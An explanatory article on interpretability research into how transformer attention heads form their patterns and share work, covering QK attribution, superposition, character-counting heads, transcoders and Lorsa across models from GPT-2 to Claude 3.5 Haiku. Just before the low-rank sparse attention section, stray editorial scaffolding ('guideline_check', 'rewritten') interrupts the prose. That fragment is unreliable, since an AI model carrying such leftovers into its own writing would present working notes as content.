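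This may have happened when a model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" had very little influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns. The failure is clearer for the Aunt Sally text, where the graph leaves out the matching of the two "Aunts". Ameisen and colleagues found that such gaps made their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

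Kamath and colleagues first measure how much each head contributes to each edge, which they call a head loading. They then use QK attribution to find out why the heads with the largest loadings attended where they did.

The first step is difficult when the two features are many layers apart, because the number of routes between them grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a path can go through one of the heads or skip attention at each layer, so there are 13¹⁰ routes across ten layers, about 138 billion, not counting the choice of positions in between. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by computing features at every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer. But the edges then pass through the original MLPs, which are not linear, so an attribution may hold only for the prompt it was computed on.

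For Aunt Sally, they found that the keys of the relevant heads matched partly on features for names in general and partly on features for names of aunts or uncles. When they removed the aunt-or-uncle features from those heads' keys at "Sally", the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt.

### Checking the colour of a banana

In one of Kamath and colleagues' cases, nearly all of the interesting computation is in the attention scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". The researchers found no clear evidence that the model works out the colour of a banana and compares it with the colour in the question.

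The answer "Yes" was traced back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and "No" to one for discordant statements. Both features received strong input from features at "banana". These inputs differed somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite answers. With attention fixed, the graph could not have traced the difference any further back.

Different heads carried the two edges. In what Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, pairing "yellow" at the query with "banana" at the key raised the score, and pairing "red" with "banana" lowered it. In the discordance heads, the signs were reversed. Each group therefore attends to "banana" in one of the two cases, and its OV circuit then writes the corresponding verdict.

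To test this, the researchers ran the yellow prompt, adding a "red" feature to these heads' query input and subtracting a "yellow" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Changing "No" to "Yes" took a stronger intervention, perhaps because several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a claim, while one discordance head can be enough to reject it.

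Strong attention between the colour and "banana" can mean that the two agree or that they conflict, depending on the head. The same heads also seem to check sums. For "18+5=23?", a feature for numbers that differ by five matched the "5", and the researchers again saw no clear sign that the model first calculated 23.

### What the attributions leave out

QK attribution explains a score only as well as the features describe the two vectors. Whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct ends up in the terms with r, which have no interpretation. When Kamath and colleagues tried to learn how the model computes "correct answer" in the World War II question, these errors hid the inputs from other tokens. The feature labels can also introduce error, because people write them after looking at examples. Ameisen and colleagues find that such labels are often much too coarse to explain when a feature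 is active.

The number of terms in an attention score also makes it hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders have about a hundred active features at each position. At that rate, a single score is the sum of about 10,000 terms, one for each pair of features, and many small terms can together outweigh the few that a person reads.

A complete account of one score would not explain the attention weight, because the weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Suppose a head gives a score of 10 to positions with feature A, 5 to positions with feature B, and 0 to all others. If the text has one B position, no A positions, and 30 others, the B position gets a weight of 0.83. Adding an A position reduces this to less than 0.01 without changing any term in the B position's score.

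A head could use this to follow the rule "attend to A if there is one, otherwise to B". Luger and colleagues point out that their analysis would miss such a rule because it studies one pair of positions at a time, and they don't know how common such rules are. QK attribution can be run at every position and includes negative terms, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered.

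*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tries to account for competition between key features by applying a softmax to the scores between one query feature and every key feature in the dictionary. This shows which features a head favours overall, but in a real text only the features that are present compete, and several of them share each position.

### Fewer terms

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to reduce the number of pairs by learning features specifically for attention. Their method, QK diagonalisation, has one set of features for a head's queries and another for its keys. Each query feature interacts only with the key feature with the same number, so a thousand features of each kind give a thousand terms instead of a million. The researchers trained the features so that adding up the terms and applying the softmax would reproduce the original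 attention pattern.

In early experiments where each feature was a single direction, Jermyn and colleagues struggled to match the head's attention patterns closely with far fewer active features than the head has dimensions. About a thousand induction features accounted for almost all of the match, and adding more did not help. The useful features were still quite interpretable and included induction on surnames, on syllables in words starting with C or K, and on words for directions. They suspect that a reasonable number of single directions can't describe how attention patterns form, and moved on to features with several dimensions.

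Singular value decomposition needs no training. It writes the QK matrix as a sum of simple parts, each with one direction for the query, g_k, one for the key, h_k, and a strength σ_k. The score becomes

score = Σ_k σ_k·(x_i·g_k)·(x_j·h_k)

The g_k are at right angles to one another, and so are the h_k. A head with 64-component queries and keys has at most 64 terms, however many features the model has.

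Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, applied this to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. They used sentences of the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". When a head put more than half its weight on one token, they discarded the largest set of terms that added up to zero or less. Usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often only two or three. A previous-token head mainly used one term, while a head that detects repeated tokens used many, as one would expect if it has to compare whole tokens.

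Franco and Crovella used the remaining directions to find which earlier heads had influenced a score. Almost every earlier head writes something that a later head's query or key can pick up, so a plain list of contributions is too noisy to use. When they counted only what each head wrote along the few directions that mattered, a few sources stood out. After they kept only the most frequent connections, their trace included 69% of the heads in a circuit that other researchers had found by patching, and 52% of the heads in the trace belonged to that circuit. Removing the signal from almost any connection they tested made the model worse at the task, and strengthening it made the model better.

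The 2024 results did not explain why singular vectors should correspond to features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) proves that they do in a simple case. Suppose training requires a high score exactly when the query contains feature x and the key contains feature y. The trained QK matrix then has one non-zero singular value, and if the model's features are spread evenly in all directions, the two corresponding singular vectors are exactly x and y. In a toy model with 100 features in 50 dimensions and a head that had to recognise 20 pairs, all 20 aligned with singular vectors. When the researchers made the features about as uneven as the most uneven they found in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75.

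Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Franco and colleagues tested the theory's prediction that a few singular vectors should account for most of a head's preference for a token. Because positions compete for attention, they subtracted the average score of the other positions from the score of the attended one. In the heads they examined in Pythia-160M, a small open model, one to four singular vectors were typically enough, and the number fell during training. The sparsity disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept their strengths, so a few strong directions alone don't explain it.

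The count of one to four probably makes these heads look simpler than they are. It is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total, and negative terms can reduce the count by lowering that total. If the terms were 5, 5, 5, −5 and −5, the total would be 5 and the count would be one, although all five terms are equally large. We also can't tell from this result what any direction means. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes a way to label directions by giving an automatic system the 16 texts that activate each one most strongly. A head that detects more features than it has dimensions can't have a separate singular vector for each feature, and in the toy model some features shared a vector when this happened.

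### Features chosen in advance

Lee and colleagues start from a feature they suspect a head uses. They collect the head's queries together with two sets of keys, one where the feature matches the query and one where it doesn't, and keep everything else as similar as possible. For each set, they multiply every component of the query by every component of the key and average the products over the query-key pairs, which gives a matrix. The difference between the two matrices isolates the effect of the feature, and its singular vectors give the directions that encode the feature in queries and in keys.

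The researchers applied this method to heads in Llama 3.1-8B that pick out items of a requested category, such as fruits, from a list. Each of five categories took up a single direction. When the researchers swapped the category components of two tokens' keys, much of the attention moved from one token to the other, but some did not, so the head evidently also uses something besides those components.

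Other prompts put nine objects in boxes and asked which box held one of them, such as the jam. Some heads find the box using both its place in the order and the object's identity. The order took up two or three dimensions and the identity nine or ten. Exchanging either component moved some of the attention, and exchanging both moved most of it. The two components left part of the score unexplained.

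These exchanges are stronger evidence than a list of large terms because they change the supposed cause and measure the attention weights after the softmax. But the method can find only features that someone thought to test. A method without that restriction would face a problem that Lee and colleagues raise. If two components both cause a head to attend to the same token, their effects on attention would not show how their meanings differ.

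## Computation shared between heads, and heads with several jobs

Tracing the causes of one head's attention is most useful when that head does one job by itself. But training doesn't require models to be organised this way. Several heads can share a job, and one head can do several, so someone who reads the heads one by one may misjudge them all.

### A rule made by two heads

Suppose a model has to learn that if a 0 came anywhere earlier, token 1 is followed by token 4 and token 2 is followed by token 5. Without an earlier 0, every next token is equally likely. Researchers call rules of this form ([A]…[B] → [C]) skip-trigrams.

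One head can't learn both rules by attending to the 0. Its OV circuit receives only the vector at the 0, so it writes the same output whether the head attends from a 1 or from a 2. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) describes how two heads can learn both. In the table, +6 and −6 are illustrative changes to a token's logit.

| Current token | Earlier 0? | Head A attends to | Head A writes | Head B attends to | Head B writes | Sum |
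|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | itself | +6 for token 4 | the 0 | nothing | +6 for token 4 |
| 1 | no | itself | +6 for token 4 | itself | −6 for token 4 | nothing |
| 2 | yes | itself | +6 for token 5 | the 0 | nothing | +6 for token 5 |
| 2 | no | itself | +6 for token 5 | itself | −6 for token 5 | nothing |

Head A has the same pattern whether or not there is a 0. Head B attends to the 0 whenever there is one, but writes nothing from it, so the 0 acts as an attention sink. When there is no 0, head B cancels head A. If we removed head B, the model would predict 4 after every 1. A reader who saw only the attention patterns would probably conclude that head B looks up the 4 or the 5 at the 0.

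In the models that Anthropic trained on this task, the heads divided the skip-trigrams between them instead of specialising as A and B.

### Superposition and duplication

Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* had introduced attention superposition, the hypothesis that several heads share one attention behaviour and that each of those heads also takes part in many others. The researchers had trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which some skip-trigrams were unusually common. When there were more incompatible skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each skip-trigram over at least two heads.

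After working out the two-head solution, Anthropic was no longer certain that superposition was the right name for it. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a post by other researchers, attributes this doubt to the clean division of tasks between the heads. Two heads with separate tasks look more like simple parts that build a complex feature than like one feature spread over both heads.

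In January 2024, Anthropic published a toy model that fits the definition better. The researchers generated five attention behaviours, each with its own attention pattern A_k and OV matrix O_k, and trained a model to fit them into two heads. A pair of learned numbers, m_k, sets how much of behaviour k goes into each head. Each head's pattern is then a blend of the five patterns, and its OV matrix is a blend of the five OV matrices in the same proportions. Adding the outputs of the two heads gives

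output = Σ_k Σ_l (m_k·m_l)·A_k·X·O_l

The terms with k = l are the five behaviours the model should reproduce. In all the other terms, the pattern of one behaviour moves the content of another, which is interference. These terms would vanish if the five pairs of numbers were all at right angles to one another, but a plane has room for only two such directions. If the pairs were evenly spaced around a circle, the dot products would be 0.31 between neighbours and −0.81 between non-neighbours.

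Interference does little harm when most entries in the patterns and OV matrices are zero, because pairing a pattern with the wrong OV matrix then rarely moves anything. This fits Anthropic's finding that signs of superposition mostly disappeared when the OV matrices were dense. The toy model was given its attention patterns, so it shows that two heads can hold five behaviours but not that a transformer would learn to compute such patterns.

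Duplication is simpler than superposition. If two induction heads both attend to "Sally" and raise its logit, either pattern shows the behaviour, and the model can still perform it with one head removed. Backup heads, which take over part of another head's function when that head is removed, are a related case. In superposition, each pattern blends several behaviours, and a reader has to combine several patterns to see any one of them.

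Models may share work between heads because doing so can be efficient. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) gives constructions in which many small heads each carry part of the information about which items are related. This limits interference when the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are items. The constructions make sharing more plausible in trained models but don't establish that it happens there.

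### Heads that count characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. This is the best-described case of heads working together in a large model, and it is neither superposition nor duplication. The model isn't given the length of each token, so it has to count the characters since the last line break, compare the total with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

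Several heads in the first layer produce the character count together. Each one attends to the line break for a certain number of tokens after it, then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. The head's output is an estimate based on which of these it is doing and on an average of about four characters per token. For example, a head that switches after 8 tokens and then attends to as many as 12 recent ones would write "about 32 characters" before the switch and "about 80" afterwards. Each head also corrects its estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

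One such head distinguishes only crudely between short and long lines. Suppose a second head switches away from the line break after 20 tokens. At token 5 both heads attend to the line break, at token 14 only the second does, and at token 30 neither does, so together they distinguish three ranges. The heads write part of the count from the line break, even though it looks like an attention sink on the map and Gurnee and colleagues call it one.

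In the first layer, the output of each counting head follows a nearly straight line as the count changes. The sum of the outputs follows a curve through several dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts apart without very long vectors. The five main heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Using 11 heads from the first two layers raises this to 0.97.

Other heads detect the end of the line. Their QK circuits match the current count with a slightly larger line width, so they attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. One of these boundary heads produces similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters are left. Others have different offsets, and the summed output of three boundary heads differs for each number of characters left.

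To test whether the model uses the count, the researchers replaced it in the residual stream with the average vector for a different count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they altered only six dimensions. The result is good evidence that the model uses the count, but it doesn't test what each head contributes.

Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to "@@", which marks positions in code diffs. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, it drew attention away from the earlier line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most left a line break as the top prediction, but a few, mostly code symbols, disrupted it strongly. Strings that drew more of the counting heads' attention away from the earlier line break tended to disrupt the prediction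 more.

Luger and colleagues don't count these heads as an example of attention superposition, because each one can be understood by itself even though the whole computation is complex. They suspect that superposition occurs in real language models but know of no confirmed example. A convincing example would be a behaviour that makes little sense in any single head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together.

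### One head with three jobs

One of the heads that Gurnee and colleagues had linked to measuring line width turned out to do more than that. Luger and colleagues looked at its attention on a wide range of text and found three behaviours:

- It attends from a line break to the previous line break, which helps the model measure the line.
- It attends between the parts of a long word that the tokenizer has split, such as from "ability" to "interpret".
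- It attends between the two parts of a year. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".

A head with several unrelated behaviours is polysemantic. To check that the head itself processes its three behaviours differently, the researchers plotted its queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they varied most. The behaviours formed separate clusters in each plot. Few of the other examples they looked at fell outside these behaviours.

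The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 the same way, and both the attention patterns and QK attribution suggested that the head handled all of them. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. So a description that fits the inspected examples can still be wrong for a whole range of inputs.

Polysemanticity doesn't imply superposition. An MLP neuron writes along one direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to tell which one occurred. A head can write in many directions. It can put line widths in one and years in another, so later layers can distinguish them without other heads. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the line-width head works alone like this. To test its three jobs more directly, they suggest building three heads that each perform one job and checking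 that together they reproduce the original.

It can also be hard to tell whether a head has several jobs or one broad job. Kamath and colleagues had found a head that selects answers in multiple-choice questions, but it attends most strongly in texts that contain no such questions. Its queries, keys and outputs form a single cloud with no clusters. The feature for "correct answer" and features for other kinds of relevant content point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head has one general job, finding the content the model is about to repeat. They aren't fully convinced, partly because they lack a description of that job precise enough to test.

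### Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

If heads are the wrong units, researchers can look for better ones in the combined output of all the heads in a layer. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) joined the heads' outputs into one vector, before multiplication by W_O, and trained a sparse autoencoder on it. Each feature direction has one segment per head, and the norm of a segment indicates how much that head contributes to the feature. A feature can therefore belong to one head or to several.

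In GPT-2 small, an average of 3 to 21 features were active at each position, depending on the layer. To measure what the reconstruction lost, the researchers replaced each layer's real output with it. The 12 layers scored between 76% and 99%, on a scale where 0% is as bad as setting the output to zero and 100% is perfect. A score of 80% means that using the reconstruction harms the model's performance a fifth as much as setting the output to zero.

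The features included "the next token is 'board', by induction", "this sentence is a question" and "this text is about pets". The researchers examined 30 randomly chosen features per layer and judged 80% of them interpretable on average, ranging from 60% to 97%. In one layer of Gemma-2B, a larger model, 90 features were active at a time, the reconstruction scored 75%, and 66% of the features were judged interpretable. The interpretability percentages rest on small samples and personal judgement.

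For each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, Kissane and colleagues then looked at the ten features to which it contributed the largest share. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so the researchers estimate that about 90% of the heads have at least two jobs. They checked one head without using the autoencoder. Its features had suggested that it both copies digits and completes web addresses, and removing it harmed performance on each task more than removing any other head in its layer.

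The 90% figure is less certain than that single check, because someone looking at ten features of the answer-selection head might have counted several jobs where Luger and colleagues suspect only one.

An autoencoder of this kind works on the result after attention has moved the information. Jermyn and colleagues note that its features therefore don't show how attention patterns form, and that different heads can produce the same feature on different texts.

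### Multitoken transcoders

Jermyn and colleagues' multitoken transcoders, described in April 2025, also model how the information moves. A multitoken transcoder takes the residual stream before a layer, at every position in a text, and predicts the output of the attention part (or the whole layer) in three steps.

1. At each position, an encoder computes how active each feature is.
2. Each feature has a fixed weight for every head in the layer. The transcoder mixes the model's own attention patterns in these proportions and uses the mixture to carry the feature's activation to other positions.
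3. At each destination, a decoder turns the activations that have arrived into a vector.

If a feature f has activation a_f(j) at position j and weight w_fh for head h, the amount that arrives at position i is

Σ_j Σ_h w_fh·A_h,ij·a_f(j)

where A_h,ij is head h's attention weight from i to j. The weights w_fh can be negative, so a feature can subtract one head's pattern from another's. The researchers often found features that attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. They don't know what this is for, but suggest that it may detect changes between tokens. No head's attention map could show it, because attention weights are never negative.

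In transcoders with 100,000 features, trained on an 18-layer transformer, many of the features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. The features for induction mostly used heads already known to do induction, and often mixed them in nearly the same proportions.

To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features were also harder to interpret and attended between apparently unrelated tokens much more often. The researchers consider this moderate evidence for attention superposition. They ask readers to treat all these results like preliminary experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

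The difference could come from heads that do similar jobs with slightly different patterns, or from heads that divide a job between them, as the counting heads do. It can't come from exact duplication, because if two heads had identical patterns, a feature tied to one could account for the output of both. The unrestricted version also has more numbers to adjust for each feature, so we should expect it to do somewhat better anyway. The experiment is therefore better evidence that single heads are poor units than that models use superposition in the strict sense.

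### Features shared between layers

Heads in different layers may share work too. Jermyn and colleagues chose layers 4 and 10 of the 18-layer model because these had the clearest induction heads. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of all the heads in layer 4, another on those in layer 10, and a third on both sets joined together. At the same error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined, so nearly everything one layer's autoencoder expressed could also serve for the other. They call this significant evidence that attention features extend across layers.

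Part of the saving may come from information that persists in the residual stream, rather than from computation shared between heads. A value vector depends only on the residual stream at its own position, before attention moves information between positions. Much of what the stream holds at layer 4, such as the identity of the token, may still be there at layer 10. A joint dictionary can then describe it once for both layers, even if their heads use it in unrelated ways. Choosing two layers with strong induction heads also makes overlap more likely than choosing an arbitrary pair.

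### Low-rank sparse attention

`-external notes, not the prose.
- The remaining sentences were already plain, so I left them mostly unchanged.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Multitoken transcoders take their attention patterns from the model. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains new heads with their own patterns. Its method, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads, each of which reads its values along one direction and writes along another. At each position, only the most active heads contribute to the output. Training minimises the difference between this output and the original layer's.

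| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active at each position | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |

Lorsa heads are simple only on the output side. Each one still has queries and keys as wide as those in the original model, because narrower ones made the reconstruction much worse. To save parameters, groups of 64 or 128 heads share one QK circuit. He et al. regard this sharing as a significant limitation because it raises doubts about whether the heads can be understood independently. Most of the Lorsa heads were also inactive.

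In a comparison of training settings, Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. The units it found were often narrower versions of known heads. One performs induction only for the word "you", a task that two induction heads in the original model split almost equally.

In Llama-3.1-8B, several narrow Lorsa heads can together specify a number in an arithmetic problem. Given "36+62=", three heads carry information about the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to those ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Another three heads identify 62 in the same way.

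He and colleagues counted the fewest original heads that together supply over 90% of each unit. In Pythia-160M, about half of the units came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and the rest from more. The paper's main text says that about 25% of units are spread over several heads, which doesn't match this breakdown in its appendix. If the breakdown is right, many units draw on more than one head, although sharing between heads is again not enough to show superposition.

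He et al. measured how clean the units were by having GPT-4o write an explanation of each one from examples and then use it to predict how the unit would behave on other text. They made 24 comparisons between Lorsa units and features from sparse autoencoders of the same size. Lorsa scored higher in 6, lower in 3 and about the same in 15.

The scores show Lorsa's units are about as easy to describe as those features, but a good description of when a unit is active may still miss what it does. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up to Gurnee and colleagues' work, reports that automatic labels for autoencoder features often miss their role in counting characters.

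### Whether the replacement describes the model

All three methods train a new network in which only a few parts may be active at a time. (Training the language model itself to be sparse is a different approach.) The resulting units could reflect that constraint more than the structure of the original model. In May 2023, Anthropic worried that such factorisations might be "a convenient lens" that reveals some features and obscures others. In a small case Anthropic described in January 2024, features learned from networks that classify handwritten digits were often easy to interpret, but the researchers had no clear sign that these features were more than clusters of similar images.

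A single induction head can copy any token, and its OV circuit uses many dimensions to do so. Attention-output autoencoders, multitoken transcoders and Lorsa give each unit only one output direction, so they have to split general copying into many units. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features, each for a particular next token, so that number is partly a product of the method. Luger and colleagues point out that behaviours like general copying might be easier to understand whole.

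Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural division between one unit and several, but found a smooth range of feature group sizes, with no obvious place in the data to draw the line. They had expected many small groups and a few large ones, because they thought skip-trigrams would need one output dimension and copying would need many.

Lorsa has another difficulty because it learns its own attention patterns. By the null-space argument, different patterns can give the same output, so matching the output doesn't prove that the replacement attends where the model does. He et al. found that Lorsa left 12.4% of the variance unexplained when they fixed its QK circuits to the original ones, and 11.3% when it learned them from random initialization. They take the improvement as a sign that Lorsa learns something the original QK circuits don't contain. Learning new patterns may help to separate mixed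 behaviours, but it also means that what causes the replacement to attend to a token need not be what causes the model to.

One reply to the objection about invented patterns is that different methods find similar units. He et al. found very similar rules for arithmetic in Lorsa and in sparse autoencoders. But both methods assume one output direction per unit, and their errors on the same layer are correlated, so they may miss the same things. Multitoken transcoders are less open to this objection because they can only mix patterns that the model produced.

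A stronger reply is to form a hypothesis from the replacement and test it on the original model. Kissane and colleagues did this for heads 5.1 and 5.5 of GPT-2 small, two induction heads that had seemed redundant. The autoencoder's features suggested that 5.1 specialises in matches of two or more tokens, while 5.5 mostly needs only one. On random repeated text, 5.1's average attention to the token that induction would copy rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 as matches got longer, while 5.5's was already 0.7 for short matches.

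They also took real text with longer matches and replaced one token so that only a single token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. None of these measurements used the autoencoder, so its training can't have produced the difference between the heads.

Kissane and colleagues also tested their features on the sentences about Mary and John that Franco and Crovella studied, in which John's name is repeated. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 small uses some signal about the position of the repeated name, but couldn't identify it. The features suggested that the signal is whether the name came before or after "and".

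To test this on the model itself, the researchers replaced the outputs of two attention layers at the repeated name with outputs from altered prompts. Outputs from prompts with different names and extra filler text, but with the repeated name on the same side of "and", preserved 93% of the model's preference for the right name, relative to setting the outputs to zero. Outputs from prompts that changed only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. The word therefore affects the original model, whatever the autoencoder's other features represent.

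## What happens to legibility as models and tasks grow

Larger models have more heads to read and more that could share a computation, so one would expect their attention patterns to be less legible. Some evidence supports this, but most of it doesn't separate the effect of size from the effects of other changes that come with it. Towell's lookup model, for example, became harder to read when its memory grew, but by then it also had an extra layer.

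### Five kinds of growth

A larger task can need more intermediate results, which heads write to the residual stream and an attention map doesn't show. But a small model can be hard to read even on a small task. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-layer transformer with one head per layer, trained to add two-digit numbers. The model learned to predict the sum, but it spread information about each token across all positions, and its attention patterns gave no indication of how it did the addition.

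Extra layers give heads more chances to move information before a later head reads it. Extra heads add more attention maps to read and more ways for training to divide a job. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, notes that a 70-billion-parameter transformer has thousands of heads, with attention patterns that cover the whole context.

Parameter counts are a poor guide to either of these. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied 12 models, including seven from Pythia, a family of open models that all learned from the same dataset. Four of the seven show how loosely parameters, layers and heads are related:

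| Model | Layers | Heads | Components in each head's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 384 | 64 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 128 | 256 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 384 | 128 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 1,024 | 80 |

Pythia-1B is larger than Pythia-410M but has a third as many heads. The 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of layers and heads, so comparing them would isolate the effect of wider vectors. Most other pairs differ in several ways.

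Context length is the easiest factor to isolate, because anyone can give the same model a longer text. A left-to-right attention head produces 5,050 weights for 100 tokens and about 5 billion for 100,000. Longer texts also allow more ways to change the weights without changing the output. Brunner and colleagues found that the longer the passage they gave BERT, the less raw attention resembled the part of it that affects the output.

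Broader training data could give each attention head more functions. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, handles line breaks, split words and years. Comparisons between Pythia models can't test the effect of broader data because the models all have the same training data.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied the usual circuit analysis methods to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 heads per layer, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* They wanted to find out how the model produces the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question once it has identified that answer. The questions came from six topics on which Chinchilla did particularly well in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions.

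They first measured how much each head and MLP directly raised the logit of the correct letter compared with the other three. Of 5,200 components, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When they patched in the outputs of all 45 from a run on another question, the model mostly gave that question's answer.

They then sorted the heads by attention pattern, after multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector. There were four rough groups:

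- Correct-letter heads attend from the final position to the letter of the right answer.
- Uniform heads attend about equally to all four letters.
- Single-letter heads mostly attend to one particular letter, whichever answer is right.
- Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens and may strengthen information that is already there.

The patterns also helped to rule out an algorithm in which the model copies each letter onto the text of its answer, finds the right text and reads the letter from there. The heads attended to the letters themselves. Each letter comes before its answer, so the vector at the letter's position can't contain anything about that answer, and the model must choose the letter mainly from information at other positions.

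Lieberum and colleagues found a head in layer 24 that attends from the final position to the text of the right answer. What it writes there helps to form the queries of the correct-letter heads in later layers. (The vector at a letter can contain information about earlier options, so a head could also work partly by elimination.)

Attention patterns were thus still useful in a 70-billion-parameter model, but it was much harder to say what the correct-letter heads were matching. The researchers reduced the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions with no loss of performance on these questions. The keys for A, B, C and D formed four clusters, and the queries pointed toward the cluster of the right answer. This suggested that the heads use a general feature for an item's place in a list, such as "second item".

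To test the idea, Lieberum and colleagues changed the prompts and checked whether the three dimensions still worked:

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between answers | Little difference |
| No introductory sentence | Little difference |
| Random capital letters instead of A to D | Recovered a third to a half of the loss |
| Numbers instead of letters | The model did poorly, and these heads did not seem to help |

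So the feature partly represents position in the list and partly the letters A to D. In the few cases the researchers examined, the heads paid almost no attention to the numbers, although someone who had seen them attend to the right letter on every ordinary question would probably expect them to attend to the right number too. It is similarly uncertain what the answer-selection head in Claude 3.5 Haiku matches.

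The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which the researchers could not explain satisfactorily. They described their results overall as noisy and sometimes contradictory. They also wondered whether the single-letter heads work together through attention superposition, but did not investigate this.

None of this shows that a smaller model would have been easier to read. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Chinchilla performed close to chance on the task, choosing the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, compared with 68% for the largest version. Explanations of what attention heads do in small models also often fail outside the examples that suggested them.

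### A quarter of the prompts

In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to a wide range of prompts. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is the best-known success rate for a large model.

One success was the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and added California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". It had therefore used the state as an intermediate step, although there was also a more direct route from "Dallas"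 to "Austin".

The estimate of a quarter is informal. Lindsey and colleagues chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as insight, and they say the rate is hard to quantify. Even their successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

The rate also provides little information about attention patterns. The graphs hold these fixed, so a prompt could count as a success even if nobody knew why any head attended where it did. Some failures may have occurred because the graphs leave out how attention patterns are formed. Because the rate covers only one model, it can't show whether legibility falls with size.

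Lindsey and colleagues compared how often the same features were active for translations of the same text. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more of its features between languages than a smaller, less capable model did. This makes the larger model simpler in one respect, because if one mechanism serves several languages, there are fewer mechanisms to work out.

### Circuits that persist

The Pythia models allow a more direct comparison between sizes. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training. They used four simple tasks, including choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

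For each task, they looked for the smallest set of connections between heads and MLPs that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. To test a set, they replaced the activations on all other connections with those from a contrasting prompt.

They studied one algorithm closely, for sentences like the one in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone. Pythia-160M completes such sentences in three steps:

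1. Induction heads detect that John's name has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence.
3. Name-mover heads use it to attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy "Mary" to the output. Copy-suppression heads separately lower the logit of the repeated name.

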